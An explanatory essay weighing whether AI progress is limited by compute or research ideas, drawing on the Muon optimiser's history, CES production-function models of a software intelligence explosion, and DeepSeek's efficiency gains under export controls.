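# Is AI Progress Limited by Compute or by Ideas? The Evidence That Could Tell

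## What it means for AI progress to be limited by compute or by ideas

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from more computing power ("compute") and from better methods. Improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, gives the same capability for less compute or more capability for the same compute. It requires research labour, which is the thinking, coding and judging done by people and increasingly by AI systems, and compute for testing the ideas that result. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about which of these two inputs holds progress back. If it is labour, AI systems that do research could speed the field up a great deal, but if it is compute, much of their work would be delayed by a lack of it.

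### One method from hypothesis to adoption

The history of Muon shows when a project needs research labour and when it needs compute. Muon is an optimiser for training language models, a rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its weights. AdamW had been the default optimiser for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Keller Jordan and his collaborators proposed Muon in 2024 on the hypothesis that ordinary updates push each weight matrix along a few dominant directions and neglect the rest. Muon takes the decaying sum of past gradients, a matrix which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths. It replaces that matrix with something close to UVᵀ, in which every direction has the same strength. This takes only a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Up to this point, the project needed research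 labour and almost no compute.

The first tests also took little compute. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) cut the record training time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 chip. They also improved the record by a factor of 1.35 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. The speedrun started from 45 minutes on eight H100 chips, and contestants had cut that to about three minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

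Researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained bigger models on more text. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) traced this to weights that kept growing during long runs. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) with AdamW, with the original Muon, and with Muon plus weight decay, a standard correction that pulls weights back towards zero. The original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay ended with a lower error than both others. The researchers derived a second correction algebraically and confirmed it in a short run. The typical size of a Muon update to a matrix with A rows and B columns is √(1/max(A, B)), so very large matrices change too little and small ones too much. Multiplying each update by 0.2·√max(A,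 B) evens this out.

With both corrections in place, Liu and colleagues compared the optimisers on models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that Muon needs about 52% as much computation as AdamW. After that comparison, they trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took well over a hundred times the computation of one 800-million-parameter run. The blogger varunneal lists the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among those later trained with Muon, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained most parts of that model with Muon, including weight decay and a rescaling of the updates.

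Estimates of how much the idea helps still differ. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) estimates that it saves 10–15% of training tokens on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but the gap between them is wide, and narrowing it would take more experiments.

### Training, experiments and AI researchers

Training compute is the computation used in runs that produce a released or deployable model, such as DeepSeek-V4. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, as in the speedrun trials, the 800-million-parameter runs, and the partial copy of Moonlight that Moonshot trained with AdamW for comparison. Moonlight itself fits both categories, since Moonshot released it and also used it to prove the method. Final runs are the visible use of compute, but Transformer's 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence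 race* cites research which found that most research and development compute goes to producing data and to internal research.

AI systems that do research need compute to run on, in addition to the compute their experiments use. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a company with enough compute to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The company could then use some of its hardware as research labour, though this may be inefficient at first. Forethought notes that if an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. A chip running an AI researcher also can't run an experiment at the same time, so a lab with fixed hardware has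 to divide it between the two.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, separates these costs when it compares human and AI researchers, counting tokens for the AI, compute for experiments and wages for people. It estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A record run in late 2025 took 2 minutes 20 seconds on eight chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $2,500 would pay for more than 2,500 such runs. Labour is therefore probably the larger cost in this contest, although there is no public count of the trials that contestants discarded.

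### When a constraint binds

The input that limits AI progress is the one for which a small increase would add most to progress, so a lab can spend heavily on compute without being limited by it. Because researchers and chips come in different units, the fair comparison is between equal percentage increases. AI research is compute-bound if more experiment compute would speed progress a lot, while more research labour, with compute held fixed, would speed it only a little. It is idea-bound if more or better research labour would speed progress a lot, while more experiment compute, with labour held fixed, would speed it only a little. Many mixtures lie in between.

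Suppose ten researchers each prepare four experiments a week, and their cluster can run a hundred a week and costs ten times their salaries. More chips wouldn't produce more results, because there are only forty experiments to run, but an eleventh researcher would add four. The lab is idea-bound even though it uses a lot of compute. If the cluster could run only twenty experiments a week, the same lab would be compute-bound. An eleventh researcher would only lengthen the queue, while each extra slot on the cluster would yield another result.

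Even a queue of experiments waiting to run is weaker evidence that compute is the bottleneck than it looks. If researchers propose two hundred experiments, four of them useful, and the lab has enough compute to run a hundred picked roughly at random, it will find about two of the useful ones. The lab could find all four by doubling its compute, or by having someone who can tell good proposals from bad ones choose which hundred to run. One of the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) argued that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of runs. That inference holds only if the runs in the backlog are about as good as people could make them.

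A lab that spends well will shift money between salaries and chips until the last dollar buys about the same progress on either, so neither input is obviously the scarce one. The effect of a large change in just one input, such as much more AI labour on the same hardware, then depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

### Three meanings of "ideas"

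People who say that ideas limit progress can mean different kinds of shortage. One is a shortage of implementation, the work of turning a known idea into code that runs. The optimiser Muon needed a lot of this work. The usual technique for splitting an optimiser's memory across many chips treats each number separately, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix, so Moonshot's engineers had to write a new distributed version.

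Idea generation, or producing many plausible candidates, is a separate activity and perhaps a less scarce one. Liu and colleagues cite nine other works on optimisers that might beat AdamW. Researchers then need judgement, which they often call "taste", to choose which candidate deserves expensive runs and to decide whether a disappointing result means an idea should be dropped or repaired. For example, a reasonable team could have dropped Muon when its lead shrank at scale.

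AI tools have improved fastest at implementation. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) still found that agents built on the models R1 and o3-mini struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed explanations of the code changes. By 2026, the company Prime Intellect had agents running optimiser research on the speedrun by themselves. It reported that Anthropic's Opus kept stopping and leaving the research loop, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours trying the same settings. An agent that writes working code for hours without considering whether the direction is worth pursuing is good at implementation but has little judgement. These observations come from particular agents in one set-up, and later models may do better.

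Research judgement may take longer to automate than coding, because code gives feedback within minutes, while evaluating a research direction can take months and a large training run. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about the value of better judgement. One called choosing experiments a crucial skill but thought that many people already excel at it and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can gain. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing better could matter a great deal.

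A field limited by ideas may therefore not speed up when it gains more workers. A thousand more competent coders help at once if the field is short of people to implement ideas, but if it is short of judgement, they mostly build more things that aren't worth building. They may also duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, whereas two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. A lab can make up for poor judgement by testing everything, but it then needs more compute for experiments, so compute becomes the constraint.

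### Software development or experimental science

Much of the disagreement is about what sort of work AI research resembles. In software development, a trial takes little time or money, so more skilled work brings more progress. In an experimental science that depends on expensive apparatus, extra staff soon have to wait to use it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay of February 2026, likens AI research to software development. It assumes, without trying to prove it, that much of the work at frontier labs is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 leaned the other way and named the running time of experiments as the main limit. They also explained that both views can look right from inside a lab, because coding takes up most of the effort in small experiments, while compute limits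 the large ones. Work on Muon, for example, began with small experiments and later required large ones.

Whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible depends on this comparison. In such an explosion, AI research labour would drive self-reinforcing AI progress while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. Forethought explains the mechanism with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

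Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At the tipping point, *r* is 1 and each doubling takes twice the effort of the one before, so an explosion requires *r* above 1. Forethought estimates *r* at roughly 1 to 4 from past efficiency gains and researcher numbers. But compute also grew over that period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from their larger experiments. Allowing for fixed hardware lowers the estimate to about 0.5 to 2. That range includes values on both sides of the tipping point, so the role of experiment compute could by itself determine whether an explosion happens.

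Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the same question in economic terms. If labour and compute are strong complements, the fixed supply of compute will stop a growing supply of AI researchers from producing an intelligence explosion. If researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better, it may not. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the compute bottleneck as the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that labour replaces compute more easily in AI research than in other industries. More efficient algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Long training runs could still slow the feedback loop, even if chips were plentiful. This matters for policy because most proposals for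 governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would not keep up with software progress of this kind.

### Data as a third constraint

Data may limit AI progress too, alongside compute and labour. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues in Transformer's article that a shortage of data will slow automated research. People learn from experience how to design experiments, judge research directions and coordinate dozens of parallel projects. Much of that experience is unrecorded or depends on studies that nobody has run yet, and Reed expects that collecting it would take months or years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, says a version of this problem already exists, because the work needs leading experts and there are few to hire.

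Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that AI systems will probably come to need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible, and labs have billions of dollars to spend on the problem. His argument shows that a better learning method can exist, but not how soon anyone will find it. Reed's argument depends on a forecast about which skills are hard to teach with synthetic data, and a few practitioners' experience supports that forecast.

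Data also overlaps with the other inputs. Labs produce some of it with compute (some guesses put this at around 20% of their total compute) and buy some of it as expert labour. Neither can quickly supply experience that takes calendar time to accumulate. If that experience is the scarce input, a lab could double its number of AI researchers and see little change in its rate of progress, and an observer who considered only compute and ideas would wrongly conclude that compute was the limit.

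## How far research labour can replace compute

If AI systems multiplied a lab's research labour by a thousand without adding chips, progress might run five times faster or more than two hundred times faster, depending on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists have a standard formula that expresses this substitutability as a single number, and much of the disagreement about AI research is over its value.

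### The formula and a worked example

The formula is a production function, which gives the output Y that two inputs, K and L, produce together. Its elasticity of substitution is constant, so economists call it CES:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in a 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour from people and AI systems combined. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress three times as fast as now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. With α = 0.5, a 1% increase in either compute or labour speeds progress by about 0.5%.

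The parameter ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1), in which case a large amount of one is of limited use without more of the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α·L^(1−α).

Take α = 0.5, hold compute at 1 and raise labour tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, 10^−0.4 is 0.398, the average of that and 1 is 0.699, and 0.699^−2.5 is 2.45. Ten times the labour makes progress about two and a half times as fast. If labour keeps growing, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, the average falls towards 0.5, and the pace can never exceed 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7. The same steps for other values of ρ give these results:

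| ρ | σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend heavily on α, so a value of ρ alone doesn't determine how fast progress could become. Davidson defends an α of roughly 0.5 on the grounds that labs pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers also want more compute, so both inputs must still be valuable. But for a lab that spends its money well, α equals compute's share of the research budget, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that this share is about two thirds. With α at two thirds, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4.

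### What makes an observation informative

This question is hard to settle with data, as the column for doubled labour shows. Under the four values of ρ, doubling labour would speed up progress by 38%, 40%, 41% or 46%. Nobody can measure a lab's rate of progress precisely enough to tell the first three apart, yet the first implies a limit of about six times today's pace, the second a limit of 32 times, and the third no limit. Even with ten times the labour, those three predictions would differ only modestly.

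An observation helps to decide between two views if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Someone who starts with even odds and sees something that had an 80% chance under one view and a 70% chance under the other ends with odds of 8 to 7, which only slightly favour the first view even though the observation fits it well. If the chances were 80% and 10%, the odds would become 8 to 1.

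Much of the evidence people cite does poorly on this test. High salaries and requests for more chips are likely for every value of ρ in the table. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay from the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point to a coincidence. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. This would happen if software progress depends on experiments, but it could also happen if investment in the field rose sharply and labs bought more of everything. Erdil and Barnett concede that the coincidence can't show how strongly research labour and compute complement each other.

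Labs whose mix of compute and labour is far from today's, in either direction, would be more informative. The formula treats compute and labour alike, so a lab with the usual staff and a tenth of the usual compute would progress at 24%, 28%, 32% or 43% of the normal pace, in the order of the table. With a thousandth of the compute, the figures are 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 27%. Even a crude measurement of such a lab could rule out some values, provided nothing else unusual about the lab affected its progress.

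### When fixed compute rules out an explosion

The CES formula describes the pace of research at one moment, but whether progress feeds on itself depends on what happens afterwards. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the formula inside an equation for growth:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms and F is the research effort that the CES formula yields from compute and labour. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent φ is above 1 if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier, and below 1 if it makes the next one harder. AI labour grows in step with A, while hardware stays fixed.

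Growth then accelerates without limit under a condition that depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, it is φ + (1−α)λ > 1, because labour then accounts for only part of research effort. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers the lab runs, so the condition becomes φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then also make growth accelerate without limit.

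Suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.3 and progress explodes. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.9 and progress falls just short of exploding. The two cases differ only in how easily research labour can replace compute, since ideas are equally hard to find in both.

These conditions concern the very long run. If σ is a little below 1, they rule out growth that accelerates for ever, but they allow a large, temporary jump. In the table, ρ = −0.2 still gives a tenfold speed-up for a thousandfold increase in labour. A policymaker could therefore be right to prepare for several years of progress in a single year, even if economists are right that an explosion is impossible.

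### The argument from complementary inputs

Davidson set out to answer an argument in an essay by Erdil and Barnett. The argument starts from the view that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. This view comes from earlier work, summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* For the chess engine Stockfish, the field with the best data, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubled efficiency about 0.83 times, with a standard error of 0.15. An explosion needs more than 1. The median estimates for computer vision and three other fields were above 1, but each rests on a single growth rate. The Stockfish estimate measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, which is closer to counting experiments than counting people. The summary also warned that hardware and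 software had improved at similar speeds, and that an explosion could be blocked if one depends on the other.

Davidson accepts this starting point and is somewhat more optimistic about the returns. He disagrees with the next premise, that research needs both experimental data and thought and that the two are complements. He replies that CES describes a chain in which one stalled input stops everything, whereas AI research offers several routes to the same goal. A lab might learn from small experiments, design better ones, or build better software around existing models, and it needs only one of these routes to work. This is a fair objection to applying one value of ρ to all of AI research, but it doesn't show that any particular route can produce much progress without large experiments.

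The argument also assumes that a fixed supply of chips means a fixed supply of experiments. Davidson replies that the supply of experiments would grow during an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. If a lab has as much compute for research as for its largest run, and a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute for that run, the lab can run a hundred of them. Better algorithms don't change this number, because they improve the experiments and the training run in equal proportion, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* explains.

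Davidson doubts that experiments have to be so large. He says the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than total compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. If he is right, this is evidence against the view that progress depends on such experiments, since a shortage of them should have slowed it. A reader disputed this history in the comments on Forethought's note, arguing that a lab that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Davidson replied that training runs had probably taken a growing share of labs' compute, but said he wasn't confident of it.

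### The manufacturing analogy

The final premise is a value for σ. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. They conclude that this is low enough for an explosion to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.43. Forethought rounds this to −0.4 and obtains the ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. Davidson was unsure how the essay arrived at its tenfold limit, which applies to the total amount of progress rather than its speed. Converting a limit on speed into a limit on total progress also requires knowing how quickly ideas become harder to find.

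Davidson's main objection is that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturing studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if their median is right, it conflicts with the manufacturing estimate, which implies that even unlimited labour would speed up progress by slightly less than a factor of six.

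Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms first find extra workers hard to use and later reorganise production around them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. That is possible, but a lab would still have to find out which new way of working is better. If that takes experiments, the available compute would again limit how fast the lab could reorganise.

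Davidson's own estimate, that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, comes mostly from considering the ceiling, or maximum speed-up, directly. He reasons that a lab with unlimited brilliant labour could optimise every part of its software, run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible and one below thirty somewhat implausible. However, the ceiling follows arithmetically from ρ and α, so a value of ρ chosen this way restates his judgement about the ceiling and adds no independent evidence for it. He also says that a sceptic could accept and defend a low ceiling.

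A reader of the note argued against a low ceiling by imagining a company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Most people would expect this company to progress far more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. If labour matters that much below the human level, it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped mattering just above it. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can reply that the aliens couldn't use the compute they already had, whereas human researchers ask for more, so labour is no longer the main limit at today's labs. Davidson considers this reply possible but implausible, because even slow aliens could use extra compute for automated searches.

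The same reader noted that compute for AI experiments has grown far more than labour, and argued that a hard bottleneck would have appeared by now if the two were strong complements. Davidson found this a convincing argument against ρ below −0.2, at least when K is raw compute. Another commenter objected that compute also became much cheaper, and that labs will buy relatively more of an input when its price falls unless they need the two in fixed proportion. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from lab data also depend on how K is measured. They obtained 2.58 with raw compute and −0.10 with near-frontier experiments.

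The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Erdil and Barnett call a software-only explosion unlikely but can't rule out that σ is 1 or more. Davidson gives it a 10–40% chance despite compute bottlenecks, and defines it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on unchanged hardware. He expects bottlenecks to matter only late in the process, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula doesn't quite support this, since the results at the two ends of that range of ρ already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold.

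Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the optimistic side into a forecast. Their model sets σ to 1 and starts when a lab can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would at first run 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. For the same 900 units of labour per researcher, the formula gives a speed-up of 30 with ρ = 0 (σ = 1), about 10 with ρ = −0.2 and about 5 with ρ = −0.4, before any allowance for duplicated work. Their median is well below the formula's 30 partly because they also used surveys of researchers and allowed for compute bottlenecks when estimating the initial speed-up. Setting σ to 1 matters more for later progress, because it removes any hard ceiling due to compute. They give a probability of about 60% that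 more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Limits from tasks that only people can do

Erdil and Barnett also point out that programmers have automated much of the coding in research, first with specialised libraries and then with AI tools, and that no explosion of discoveries followed. They think this suggests that research tasks complement one another, so that when one speeds up, the others still limit overall progress. They add that it provides little evidence about whether experiments are the limit.

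Several models from 2026 take up this idea and treat the tasks that AI can't yet do as the limit. In an "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, AI systems can pick every apple up to a certain height, and people have to pick the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists introduced in a note from METR (2026), uses a series of simple models to examine whether to expect capabilities to grow faster. According to Tadepalli, that paper distinguishes how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, a distinction he develops in his own model.

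Tadepalli treats research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which AI can perform. If L is the human research staff and *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, then research output can never exceed L·(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited AI labour. Here σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, measures how easily one research task can replace another. When AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about six times what the human staff would produce alone. At 90%, it is about 370 times. Tadepalli's ceiling rises as AI systems learn to do more tasks, whereas the ceiling in Davidson's version of the formula is fixed for a given amount of compute.

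An explosion in this model needs two kinds of improvement, each fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI systems must quickly take over the tasks people still do, or those tasks will slow the rest of the research. The compute needed to run each system must also fall, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips supports only a fixed number of AI researchers, who must cover more and more tasks.

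To estimate the speed of automation, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He also estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This is 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. However, the estimate of task lengths relies on just 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. If he includes tasks of one hour or more, the estimate falls to about 1.4 times the required speed.

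Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI is becoming more compute-efficient at a given task. They range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and the pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research effort brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the one doubling needed for an explosion. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

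In this model, "compute" means the chips that run AI researchers. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, as Tadepalli says, so it represents a lab that never waits for an experiment. If a fixed supply of experiments were another complementary input, the conditions for an explosion would be harder to meet.

A lab held back by tasks that only people can do could easily look like one held back by compute. In both, AI systems would write most of the code and the pace of progress would change little. But more experiment compute would speed up the compute-bound lab, while the other would gain more from hiring people who can do those tasks or from a new model that takes over some of them.

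## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains show

If research labour can replace compute, a lab with good researchers and few chips should still progress quickly. The usual example is DeepSeek, which built its models under US export controls. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. The controls limited Chinese labs' hardware but left their researchers in place, so they are somewhat like an experiment on how a shortage of compute affects research.

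DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, a month later. It is mostly true that DeepSeek came close to its American rivals' results with far less compute, and that better ideas made up the difference. But this doesn't show that ideas can replace compute in general, as many people concluded. DeepSeek could learn from the labs it was trying to catch up with, and the cost it published leaves out its experiments.

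### How much compute DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's best-known number is the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the last stage, which shapes how it answers, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

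The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million hours.

However, the figure covers only training compute, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of a model in the R1 series, which DeepSeek had to train as well. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which could supply about 18 million chip-hours in a full year, more than six times what the final run used. Even if the company had owned no other chips, it could have used several times as much compute on experiments as on V3. DeepSeek's total number of chips therefore matters more here than the $5.6 million, but the V3 report doesn't give that number.

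The compute gap with American labs was still large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and offers a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled. It also reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A tenfold gap therefore fairly describes the final training runs and probably some labs' total compute budgets. But there is no comparable public figure for the compute DeepSeek used on experiments, which is the figure needed for the argument about ideas.

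### How the main savings work

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists largely of many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In each expert layer, a router scores 256 experts for the token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. A shared expert also processes every token.

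By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With every parameter active, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times as many. The real reduction in compute is smaller, because a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token is usually less capable than one of the same size that uses them all.

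A router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. The usual fix adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

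Latent attention saves memory when the model runs. To produce each new token, a language model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, using two stored sets of numbers, called keys and values. This cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 multiplies each token's representation by a matrix that compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers. It stores only that list and a small extra key for the token's position, then rebuilds the full keys and values from them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. At that rate, memory that used to hold one long conversation can hold about fifteen. The method does little to make training V3 cheaper, but it helps labs generate the long outputs that reasoning models require.

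Low-precision training stores and multiplies many of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. These numbers take half the memory, and the chip can multiply them about twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil a long training run. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the heavy multiplication and kept higher precision for the more sensitive steps. The company describes V3 as the first proof that this works on an extremely large model.

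DeepSeek also had to deal with slow communication between machines. V3's experts are spread across many chips, which can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek's engineers rescheduled the work so that the chips process one batch while the data for another is in transit, which eliminated nearly all of the waiting.

Of these savings, the scheduling is the clearest case of labour replacing compute, since careful engineering got more work out of the same chips. The architecture is a less clear case, because DeepSeek had already validated latent attention and its version of mixture of experts in a full training run of an earlier large model, V2. DeepSeek also didn't originate the basic idea of sparse experts. Its report presents its design as a refinement of earlier ones such as Google's GShard.

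### How close the results came

V3 nearly matched a good American model that had come out seven months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared models from several years on benchmarks typical of their time. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but scored 12.1 points lower. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's release.

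Comparing training compute with capability makes the efficiency easier to see. Epoch AI publishes estimates of both. For capability, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
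| R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative. If these figures are accurate, the updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of its training compute, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of its training compute.

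Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's results don't undermine the case for export controls. He reasoned that the field constantly finds ways to get more from a given amount of compute, so a later model should cost less than an earlier one of equal ability. Chris McKay, summarizing the essay for Maginative, wrote that Amodei saw DeepSeek's advances as impressive but expected.

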